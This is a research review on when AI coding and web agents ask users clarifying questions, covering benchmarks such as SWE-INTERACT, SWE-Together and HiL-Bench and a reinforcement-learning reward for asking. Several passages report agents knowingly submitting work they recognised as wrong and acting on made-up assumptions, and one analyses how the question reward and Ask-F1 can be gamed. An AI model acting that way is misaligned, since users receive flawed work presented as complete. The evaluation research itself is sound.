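*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found large benefits from late information on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding routes. In one test, the user left out a detail and supplied it after 60% of the actions that the agent would have taken without it. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 22 tasks without the late message and 91 with it. It gained 70 tasks that it had failed without the message and lost one that it had completed. The other five models each gained between 27 and 55 tasks and lost between two and five.

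These runs averaged 10 to 15 actions, about as many as on MCP-Atlas, so late answers can be useful even in short tasks. They may help more in web tasks because the agent can often correct one field and continue. In one example, an agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user names a different starting point. The agent succeeds if it changes the starting point and recalculates the route. In a failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form.

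Late requirements do not consistently worsen newer models' results. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same 30 web tasks, once with all the requirements given at the start and once with some given along the way. Results were better with gradual delivery in 32% of cases, worse in 28% and the same in 40%. Agents usually needed more actions when requirements arrived gradually, which fits the pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, where the main effect of late answers was extra work.

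How the program delivers a late message also affects the agent's performance. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the original request to include the new requirement, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash satisfied 72% of the requirements instead of 65%, and used fewer actions. When they reset the browser and made the agent start again, it satisfied only 59%. Late answers may therefore be more useful if developers add them to the original instructions and keep the work already done.

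Zhang and colleagues also point out a problem with timing messages by the percentage of a run completed. They sent each new requirement when the agent reached a certain stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results. On a typical task, the latest agent reached the first such stage 36 percentage points further into its run than the earliest agent did. So an answer sent at the 30% point may reach one agent before it has made an important choice and another after. Gulati and colleagues adjusted for the length of each model's runs, but not for the order in which it did things.

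### What the experiment leaves out

Gulati and colleagues present their results as evidence that supplying information earlier is not always better, but later in the paper they write that earlier is always better. Their figures mostly support the later statement. On MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, supplying any of the four kinds of information at the 10% point gave the highest success rate or tied for it.

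The experiment's design made this result likely. The agents received each answer without interrupting anyone or waiting for a reply, so an early answer could hardly hurt them, even if they would have found the same fact in the next file. The experiment measures what an agent loses by waiting, but not what the user gains when the agent finds the answer by itself. In the invoice example, that gain was the reason to ask at step 10 instead of step 2. There can be other reasons to ask early. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent with other work to do can continue with it while it waits.

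The agents also didn't need to notice that information was missing. A real agent may not be able to notice until well into its work, as with the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks.

Li and colleagues found in *SWE-Clar* that agents did worse when they could keep asking while they coded. In the results here, late answers kept much of their value on SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that the *SWE-Clar* finding isn't explained by late answers being useless for coding. The tasks differ a great deal, though. SWE-Bench Pro agents repair existing code, while *SWE-Clar* agents build new software with many requirements that affect one another.

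### When models choose the moment themselves

In a separate study, Gulati and colleagues gave three models an ask tool and let them decide when to use it. Each model completed 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany. The prompt warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to use the tool to ask for it.

GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Sonnet 50%. Nearly three quarters of all first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through. GPT-5.2 often followed up, averaging 1.7 questions in the sessions where it asked any, while Sonnet never asked more than one.

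Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. Both models asked about goals far later than the 10% point that worked best on MCP-Atlas. But in their discussion, they place GPT-5.2's average within the useful period for inputs, which contradicts their conclusion for that kind of information. On TheAgentCompany itself, agents that learned the goal scored between 0.08 and 0.12 regardless of when they learned it, so there is no evidence that asking earlier would have helped in these sessions.

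The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable either. The researchers timed the supplied answers as a percentage of the task's expected length, but the models' own questions as a percentage of the session's actual length. If an agent took 40 actions on a task expected to take 20, a question at action 20 would come at 50% of the actual length but 100% of the expected length.

Sonnet succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, even though Sonnet asked less often and slightly later. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, but acknowledge that they can't separate this from other differences between the models. In their examples, they describe GPT-5.2's questions as specific, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter, and Sonnet's as broader, which doesn't favor their explanation. Sonnet also asked nothing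 in 77 of its 100 sessions, so some or all of its 11 successes may have involved no questions.

How often a model asks varies between experiments. Pu and colleagues had also tested these models on TheAgentCompany with the same warning in the prompt, but on a larger selection of tasks. There, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Sonnet in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. Gemini 3 Flash, which never asked in the 300-session study, asked in half of its attempts on MCP-Atlas but in none on SWE-Bench Pro.

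## SWE-INTERACT and SWE-Together: requirements that emerge when the user reviews the work

In the experiments described so far, the simulated user knew every requirement from the start. Real users often don't know what they want until they see some of the work. Suppose the billing agent shows the user a finished export, and the user notices that it lists canceled invoices as negative amounts, which the accountants' software can't read. The user had never thought about canceled invoices, so asking at the start whether there was anything else to know wouldn't have helped. A specific question about canceled invoices might have, but the agent had no reason to ask it.

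To uncover a requirement like this, an agent has to show the user a plan, a sample or a draft and wait for a reaction. This is an approval request, but the user may reply with a new requirement instead of a yes or no. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two benchmarks from June 2026, are built around such reviews.

### What users do when they see a draft

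Both benchmarks draw on *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. The figures below are for the September 2026 release, which has almost 18,000 sessions, up from about 6,000 in the first release.

In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back on about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort users into types. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the details of how the agent carries it out. Users who changed their goal partway accounted for only 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8% of the others.

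The action that ends planning makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was the agent's last action before 14.7% of user interruptions. Many of these users were probably rejecting a plan they had just read, before the agent had written any code.

This evidence doesn't show that an earlier question would have failed. A correction may contain a new requirement or repeat an instruction that the agent ignored, and the labels don't distinguish between the two. The model that labeled pushback also agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 prompts. The developers all chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the codebase of the company that makes the recording tool.

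Many coding sessions also don't include a long review. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examined 4,782 sessions from programming tools made by JetBrains. About half contained a single user message, and a third contained three or more.

### A simulated user who inspects the code

Raghavendra and colleagues took 75 tasks with complex requirements, 25 from each of three existing benchmarks. In the original version of each task, the agent receives complete instructions and works alone. In the interactive version, a simulated user holds those instructions and opens with a short, vague request. The agent explores the code, writes a plan and shows it to the user, who approves any reasonable plan without examining it closely. The agent then writes a first version of the code and asks the user to review it.

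At that point, the simulated user can search the agent's files and read the changes, but can't edit anything or run tests. It raises one problem at a time, waiting for the agent to fix each one before looking again, until it has no more complaints. After the agent submits its work, the original tests determine whether it succeeded.

In one task, the agent has to write code that lets a single network connection carry several independent streams of data. The user accepts the plan, asking only that one function also return an error. After the first version, the user objects to the configuration options. The next three reviews concern the traffic counters, the function that opens a stream, and a missing function that returns a stream's number.

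Unlike the billing user, this user had all these details from the beginning. The simulator is instructed to hold most of them back until it reviews the code, and to answer early questions about details with replies like "your call". *SWE-INTERACT* therefore assumes that early questions yield little information and tests how agents cope. It can't measure how often real users would be unable to answer.

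The simulated user also accepts plans without objecting, which is questionable because the interruptions in *SWE-chat* suggest that many real users object to a plan as soon as they see it. If so, an agent could discover some requirements earlier and with less effort than this benchmark allows. The simulated user also combines two user types from *SWE-chat*. It starts like a "vague requester", who says little and rarely corrects details, but reviews the work like an expert nitpicker, who gives precise instructions.

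### Half as many tasks solved

The table compares the two versions for five models, all of which are now old. The interactive results are averages of two runs, one with Claude Opus 4.7 playing the user and one with GPT 5.5 playing the user.

| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved in the interactive version | Agent's steps | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 27% | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
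| GPT 5.5 | 48% | 25% | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | 17% | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25% | 15% | 86 → 144 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 19% | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |

In the interactive version, the two best models solved about half as many tasks, took more than three times as many steps, and cost two to three and a half times as much. The drop is too large to be chance, but the order of the models is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's interactive result is 20% to 34%, which includes GPT 5.5's result and overlaps Gemini's interval of 12% to 24%.

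Kimi K2.6 checked in with the user at a sensible moment, but it usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could raise anything else. With Opus 4.7 as the user, it averaged three exchanges per task, while the other models averaged between six and eight. Agents in *SWE-Clar* also ended their conversations with the client too soon.

### Answers that the agent receives and loses

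The stronger models had less trouble finding out what the user wanted. Raghavendra and colleagues broke each task into small goals and used a language model to check the agent's plan and every later version of the code against them. Some models' plans covered more than 80% of the goals before the user had reviewed anything. By the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of the goals on average but passed the final tests in only 19% to 27% of attempts.

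To find out why, the researchers had GPT 5.5 label the causes of 287 failed attempts. An attempt could have several labels.

| Cause of failure | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The agent understood the requirement but made a technical mistake | about a third |
| The user stated a requirement earlier, but the final code lacks it | about a third |
| The agent misunderstood a requirement, or assumed something instead of asking | about 14% |
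| The user never stated the requirement | about 12% |
| A later change broke something that had worked | the rest |

Only the 14% clearly includes cases where another question might have helped. The paper attributes the 12% to its simulator, although an agent that submits early, as Kimi did, may also leave the user no chance to speak. The percentages are shares of labels, so the proportion of failed attempts with a forgotten requirement could be different.

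The label "forgotten" is loose for the second cause, because it covers any stated requirement that the agent didn't carry out. In one example, the agent was changing Kombu, a Python library for passing messages between programs. The user wanted the software to notify any message receiver that was canceled. Later, the user asked for a way to promote a different receiver by hand, and said that the one it replaced should get the same notification. The agent added the promotion function but left out the notification. Applying the earlier instruction to the new function was harder than remembering it.

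A well-timed check-in is therefore wasted if the agent doesn't use the answer later. Suppose the billing agent asks about rounding at step 10 and learns that it should round every line. At step 50, the user asks for a column of monthly totals. The agent copies the calculation from the monthly report, which rounds only the total, so the file is wrong.

Newer models have this problem too. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, a series of requests on the same code and retested the earlier ones after each change. Of the requirements that had worked and were retested, 11.4% failed a later test. The paper concludes that an agent should stop when everything the user has asked for works, not just when the latest complaint is resolved. An agent could also keep the user's answers in one place. In *DynaRev*, one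 model satisfied more requirements when the researchers wrote late additions into the original request.

### Does revealing requirements one at a time cause the drop?

Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the interactive test with a neutral user, who gave the requirements when the agent asked for them. On the networking task, this user described everything in the first message, commented once on the plan and accepted the first version.

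Four of the five models had nearly twice as many exchanges with the user who revealed requirements piecemeal as with the neutral user. Those four also solved 3 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks, while Kimi solved slightly more. With 75 tasks and one run per user, these differences are only two to five tasks per model, so each is weak evidence on its own.

They are also small compared with the overall drop. Across the five models, each condition had 375 attempts. Agents succeeded in 131 with complete instructions, 86 with the neutral user and 73 with the piecemeal user. So they lost 45 successes even when the user was willing to explain everything, compared with 58 when the user was piecemeal. Some details probably went missing because the agent didn't ask for them or the simulated user described them less exactly than the written instructions did.

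Agents can solve more tasks when the user reviews their work at greater length. When GPT 5.5 played the piecemeal user instead of Opus 4.7, most models had 1.5 to 2 times as many exchanges, and the user inspected the code far more often. Agents solved 80 tasks with GPT 5.5 as the user and 73 with Opus 4.7. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that the agents ended up with more complete requirements.

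Other experiments, by Feng and colleagues, found no penalty for giving requirements gradually. The 12 models they tested completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received reports of what still failed. A program tests the code after each stage and sends whatever requirements the agent hasn't yet met, so the process can't end early because a user forgets a requirement or the agent stops too soon. The agents also got more chances to work on the code, which may explain part of the improvement.

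Slinko and colleagues split 700 existing tasks into three successive requests that together kept every original detail. This roughly doubled the cost but had no consistent effect on how many tasks four models solved. Late requirements therefore seem to add work, as they did in the coding tests of Gulati and colleagues. The larger loss in *SWE-INTERACT* probably comes from requirements that the agent never received in full or didn't carry through to the end.

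Real users can also give wrong answers, which *SWE-INTERACT* doesn't test. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions from a commercial coding assistant. Of the sessions that changed code, only 19% opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause, and fewer than 1% stayed that way for five turns in a row. The paper then tested four models with two simulated users, one always clear and correct, the other sometimes vague and sometimes blaming the wrong part of the program. Three did worse with the second, more realistic user. GPT-6 Astra's score, which gives less credit for solutions that take more turns, fell from 0.66 to 0.58. An agent should therefore check a user's explanation of a fault against the code, even when the agent asked for it.

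### SWE-Together: counting corrections

Wu, Zhao and colleagues based their simulated users on particular people. They started with 11,260 recorded sessions, 5,851 of them from *SWE-chat*, and kept those with a clear goal, a result they could check and code they could restore to its original state. This left 109 tasks.

For each task, a language model identified what the original user had asked for and what had prompted each message. During the test, another model plays that user. After each agent turn, the simulated user sees a summary of what the agent did and either stays silent or sends one message, such as a question, a correction or a new requirement. If the original user complained about a missing test and the new agent has already written it, the simulated user can skip the complaint.

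Four people compared simulated and real conversations and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of judgments, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But for most models, the simulated user conveyed only 72% to 74% of what the original user had asked for, after weighting.

Besides checking the final code, the researchers measured how much correction each agent needed:

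User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

Users make a correction when they say that the work is wrong or incomplete, and a nudge when they only hint at it. A session with one correction and two nudges scores 1.4. New requests and ordinary questions don't count toward the score.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks (63%) and had the lowest average User Correction score (1.38), while MiniMax-2.7 solved the fewest (40%) and had the highest score (2.17). Across all seven models, the correlation between success and User Correction was −0.92, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Much of that correlation comes from the models at the two ends. Four models in the middle solved 52% to 58% of tasks and scored 1.53 to 1.59, and the two of them that solved more tasks needed slightly more correction.

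The correlation is also unsurprising, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. User Correction is a poor measure of whether an agent checked in well. An agent can get a lower score either by asking a good question that prevents a mistake or by guessing correctly. If an agent shows a rough draft early to invite objections, an objection counts against it as much as one to a finished product would.

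Neither benchmark lets the simulated user edit the code, although real users often do. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found user changes in 59% of *SWE-chat* sessions. When it inserted plausible but wrong edits while agents worked and attributed them to the user, nine models solved 7.7 percentage points fewer tasks on average. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the agent left the conflicting code in place. When an edit contradicts the task, the agent has a good reason to stop and ask the user whether to follow the edit or the task.

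It is hard to learn about timing from *SWE-Together*, mainly because the simulated user can't interrupt. Real users sometimes do, but here an agent that misreads the request in its first minute can keep building on the mistake until it chooses to end its turn. The agent decides when it gets feedback, and the study didn't vary when that happened. A test of timing would have to stop the same agent at different points, such as after the plan, a small sample and the full draft, and compare how many requirements the user raised and how much work the agent had to redo.

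## HiL-Bench: gaps that appear only during the work, and training a model to ask about them

HiL-Bench, from Scale AI, is a set of 300 tasks, half of them coding and half database queries. Each has several missing or conflicting details, most of which an agent can't notice until it looks at the code or the data. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask about these gaps, then trained a model to do it better. In the original tests, the best model solved about a quarter of the tasks when it had to decide for itself what to ask. By December 2026 the best score was 80%.

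### Three to five blockers in every task

HiL-Bench takes its coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and its database tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent turns English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The agent can inspect the tables, read column descriptions and look up the organization's business definitions. The researchers chose tasks that top models could solve about 85% of the time when given three attempts and complete information.

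Trained annotators then planted three to five blockers in each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is an information gap that the agent can't resolve without asking.

| Type of blocker | Share in coding tasks | Share in database tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 38.5% | 45.3% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick |
| Ambiguous request | 30.2% | 41.3% | Select "countries in the Middle East", a group that different users define differently |
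| Contradictory information | 31.3% | 13.4% | Report on schools in northern California, with a list of schools from southern California |

Each blocker had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, fit the task, and matter enough that a wrong assumption would make the result unusable. It also needed exactly one correct answer, which the agent couldn't find in the files, tests or database, deduce from the answer to another blocker, or guess. The last criterion ruled out common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer might guess them.

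Human reviewers checked every task in five or six rounds. The researchers also tested each task on reference models. They kept it only if the models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking questions, and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

In the invoice example, the rounding rule would count as an ambiguous request because the code contains two rules and gives no reason to prefer either. The file format would not count if the agent could find it in an older export.

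The agent asks questions through an ask tool that is much stricter than the simulated users in other experiments. Llama 3.3 70B, an old open model, compares each question with a description of every blocker and some sample phrasings. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer. If the question is irrelevant or too broad, the tool returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers two blockers gets only one answer.

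This makes scoring consistent, but the judging model makes mistakes. In a check against human labels, it recognized 91% of the valid questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were valid. The wrongly rejected questions matter more, because an agent needs every answer to solve the task. If an agent asks one valid question about each of four blockers, and the judge independently accepts each with probability 0.91, the chance that it accepts all four is 0.91⁴, or about 69%. On the other 31% of tasks, the agent has to rephrase at least one valid question after the tool rejects it as irrelevant.

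### What exploration adds

HiL-Bench tested whether agents have to explore before they can ask by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with the ask tool but no access to the database or the business definitions. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself.

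An agent could suspect some of the other gaps from the request alone. The phrase "quick pit stops" is obviously vague, but the business definitions might well explain it, and the agent only learns that they don't by looking them up. The request gives no hint of other gaps. One database has seven similarly named rating columns, and an agent that hasn't seen them can't ask which one holds the overall rating. In both cases it is better for the agent to read first, like the billing agent that asks at step 10 instead of step 2.

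The evidence comes from one model on database tasks only. Contradictions are more than twice as common among blockers in coding tasks as in database tasks, so an agent could probably detect more of the gaps in coding tasks before opening a file.

HiL-Bench also doesn't show that the agent has to ask in the middle of its work. It discourages asking before exploring, but on a database task the agent could still read everything relevant, ask all its questions together, and then write the query. Even a late question does little damage on these tasks, because the agent can rewrite the query in one step.

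### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

The researchers score an agent's questions with three measures:

Question precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

Blocker recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either of them is low. Suppose an agent resolves four of a task's five blockers but asks 50 questions to do it. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or about 14.5%.

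According to the paper, this design stops agents from raising their score by asking many questions. However, the formula counts a question as relevant even if the agent has already resolved the blocker it asks about. An agent that resolves two of four blockers with four questions has an Ask-F1 of 50%. If it then repeats a successful question six times, its precision rises to 80% and its Ask-F1 to 62%, although it has learned nothing new. The tested models don't seem to have done this. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, asked about 2.4 relevant questions per database task and resolved about 2.4 blockers.

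Ask-F1 also doesn't measure when an agent asks. One that asks all its questions after building the wrong thing gets the same score as one that asks them beforehand.

### How much models lost when they had to ask

The table gives the results for the four models in the main experiment, all now old. The two "solved" columns are pass@3.

| Model and tasks | Solved with full information | Solved with the ask tool | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
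|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
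| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

Models did worse on the coding tasks than on the database tasks, probably because their training covers common programming practice so well that they fill a gap with the usual solution without identifying it as a guess. Their training provides fewer likely answers to a database question about an organization's own definitions.

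The scores are also low because an agent that resolves three of four blockers fails just like one that asks nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in database tasks, which have about four each. As a rough estimate, if it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each blocker, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. It solved 39%. The same calculation gives about 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 35%.

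For GPT-5.4 the calculation gives less than 1%, but the model solved 17% of the database tasks. It may have asked everything it needed to on a few tasks and almost nothing on the rest, or it may have occasionally guessed an answer that the annotators thought nobody could guess.

The current version of the paper also covers GPT-5.5, which solved 32% of the coding tasks, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the blockers in those tasks, and the calculation predicts a success rate of almost exactly 32% for that recall.

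### False beliefs, vague questions and knowing submission

The researchers had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and found a typical pattern for each company's models.

The GPT models acted confidently on false beliefs. When the task was to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 searched for any badge. On another task, the business definitions stated that the production database had no column for economic resilience, but GPT-5.4 used such a column anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". The ask tool made little difference to these models because they rarely detected missing information. They averaged fewer than two questions per task.

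Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions on database tasks, an average of 6.6, but nearly two thirds were too broad or off target. The pattern didn't hold on coding tasks, where Gemini averaged 2.7 questions and Claude Opus 4.6 was the least precise.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report in their summary that this happened in 45% of its "alignment failures", a category for attempts in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, made something up or knowingly submitted bad work. That percentage is less striking than it sounds because it represents 9 of 20 failed database attempts, and Claude had no tool for asking questions in those attempts.

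Even with the tool, Claude submitted against the evidence in 8 of 20 such failures, GPT-5.3-Codex in 12 of 34, and Gemini in 11 of 35. Only Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible. Those failures are the easiest to catch, since the scaffold could look for such a remark and require the agent to ask a question before submitting.

The classifications are only moderately reliable evidence. The labeling model produced almost identical labels when it was rerun on the same attempts, but the researchers only spot-checked those labels against human judgment.

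### Newer models solve most of the tasks

Results from newer models supersede the paper's conclusion that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and Grok 4.7 76%. These three models' margins of error overlap, so their order could be different. GPT-6 Astra scores 65%, Gemini 4 Argon 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 59%.

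These scores appear to be pass@3, because several older models have nearly the same scores as in the paper. GPT-5.4, for example, has 10% in the ranking and 9% in the paper. Other models score much higher in the ranking than in the paper, with no explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 24% to 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 20% to 35%, so the test may have changed. It is safer to compare models within the ranking, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6.

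Progress was uneven, and newer models with better general abilities did not always ask better questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35%, no better than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, down from 40% for GPT-5.5.

The best scores are now in the range that the older models reached with complete information, but agents could still be missing many blockers. By the same rough calculation as before, an agent that resolved only 80% of the blockers in each attempt would resolve all four in at least one of three attempts on about 79% of tasks. A user who ran that agent once would often get a result that contains a wrong assumption.

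The ranking also has no Ask-F1 scores for the newer models, so it doesn't show whether they ask better questions or just more of them. Developers may also have trained models on similar tasks, since 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public.

### The same models in commercial scaffolds

All the models in the paper ran in SWE-agent, a research scaffold. Scale Labs notes that the models were told in the system prompt that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask when they couldn't resolve something from the environment. HiL-Bench therefore measures how well agents ask when instructed to.

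The agents asked much less in commercial products. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran some of the tasks in scaffolds that developers use every day, with the default prompts and the products' own ask tools. GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 7% in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 3% in Claude Code. The makers of some scaffolds had in effect decided when the agent could ask, by strongly discouraging questions once it had finished planning or preventing them altogether.

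The researchers then added a separate ask tool and more insistent instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask. Codex then asked 4.7 questions on average, up from 0.5, and its pass@3 rose to 53%. The same changes had little effect on Claude Code, whose pass@3 reached 12%.

Claude Code responded more to a different instruction. The original wording let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer. When the researchers told it that even implicit answers in the code were not good enough, its pass@3 improved by 22%, presumably in relative terms, since its best result was 15%. This rule helps on HiL-Bench because the annotators made sure the code never contains the answer, but it would be a bad rule for most real work, where the code often does.

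The study also suggests that when models ask depends partly on the scaffold, as the number of questions did in *AM-Bench*. In SWE-agent, GPT models tended to ask early, while Claude models explored more first. In Codex, GPT-5.5 also explored more before asking.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh et al.) concludes that the agents' real problem is "knowing when to ask". Its main evidence is low blocker recall, which measures whether an agent asks about a gap at all. Recall doesn't measure timing, so an agent could have perfect recall even if it asked every question an hour too late.

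### Training Qwen3 32B

HiL-Bench also tried to improve a model's questions through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that earned higher rewards more likely. It used Qwen3 32B, an open model that is small by current standards, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. It trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and held back 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

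The reward for an attempt has two parts:

- For each question, the model receives +0.3 if the question targets a blocker, and −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats one that the model has already resolved.
- At the end, the model receives the share of the task's blockers that it found. Three out of four, for example, earn 0.75.

The results come from a chart in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues. The chart marks the scores for training on the other kind of task less clearly than the rest, but they appear to be 30% and 12%.

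| Tasks used for testing | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind of task | Ask-F1 after training on the same kind | Pass@3 before training | Pass@3 after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

After the small model was trained on database tasks, its Ask-F1 on them was about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although the trained model was scored on only the 30 test tasks. On coding tasks, its Ask-F1 remained below that of all four larger models.

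The evidence that the model asks better questions is stronger than the evidence that it solves more tasks. With 30 test tasks, the increase in pass@3 amounts to about four more database tasks and two more coding tasks.

Training on one kind of task produced nearly half the Ask-F1 gain on the other kind (12 of 28 points on database tasks and 8 of 17 on coding tasks). The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than learning rules specific to databases or code.

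The transfer shows that the model learned something general, but this may have been simpler than telling a real gap from an apparent one. Both kinds of task have three to five blockers, the same ask tool and the same judge, so a model that learned to look around and then ask about four specific things would do better on both. The improvement in precision shows that the model didn't just ask more, but it could have become more precise by learning to phrase its questions narrowly enough for the judge.

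The experiment also doesn't compare the trained model with one that received stronger instructions instead. The increase from 7% to 53% in Codex came from instructions and an extra tool alone, so some of the gains may be possible without training.

### What the reward encourages

Consider the reward for a single question, leaving aside the final reward. If the question has a probability p of being relevant, its expected reward is:

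0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1

This is positive when p is greater than 0.25, so a question is worth asking if it has more than a one in four chance of being relevant.

The final reward lowers the threshold further. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.25 at the end, so a successful question is worth 0.55 in total. Asking increases the expected reward when 0.55p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. A model trained to maximize this reward will ask even if five out of six questions are likely to be useless.

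The reward can therefore favor different behavior from Ask-F1. The table applies both to a task with five blockers.

| Questions asked | Blockers found | Ask-F1 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 57% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| 12 | 5 | 59% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 4 | 14.5% | −2.6 |

An agent that asks two questions and finds a blocker with each has a higher Ask-F1 than one that asks ten and finds four, but it gets a lower reward. Favoring the agent that finds more blockers makes sense on HiL-Bench, because an agent must find all five to solve the task. But a user might prefer two useful questions to ten that include six pointless ones. The reward penalizes interruptions only by subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant question, so a relevant question carries no penalty however long it takes to answer. Other researchers have since trained agents with rewards that account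 for the user's effort.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent solves the task, so an agent that finds every blocker and then ignores the answers gets the full reward. The trained model evidently used some of the answers, since it solved more tasks, but the reward didn't discourage the kind of failure seen in *SWE-INTERACT*, where agents received a requirement and left it out of the final code.

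When the agent asks doesn't affect the reward either. The billing agent receives the same +0.3 and the same larger final reward whether it asks about rounding at step 10, before it writes the function, or at step 60, after building everything on the wrong rule.

Training on this reward can still influence timing indirectly. The judge rejects vague questions, so the model has a reason to read the code or the tables before asking. Its steps are also limited, so it can't delay its questions indefinitely. Within those limits, the reward gives the model no reason to ask before it starts building rather than after, even though early answers are often more useful.

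Training could penalize work that the agent has to redo after an answer. This would be closer to what the user cares about than rewarding early questions, which might make the model go back to asking before it had read anything. The agent could then explore without penalty, provided it didn't build on a guess. To apply the penalty, researchers would have to identify which actions depended on the missing fact, a step that the HiL-Bench training didn't include.

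### Tasks where asking is always right

Every HiL-Bench task needs at least three questions, so an agent never sees a task where it should ask nothing. That works for testing whether agents notice gaps, but it makes the benchmark risky to train on. A model that learned to ask four questions on every task would do well on HiL-Bench, but it would also interrupt the user four times unnecessarily when a request was complete. Llama 3.1 70B behaved similarly on Ambig-SWE when strongly encouraged to ask.

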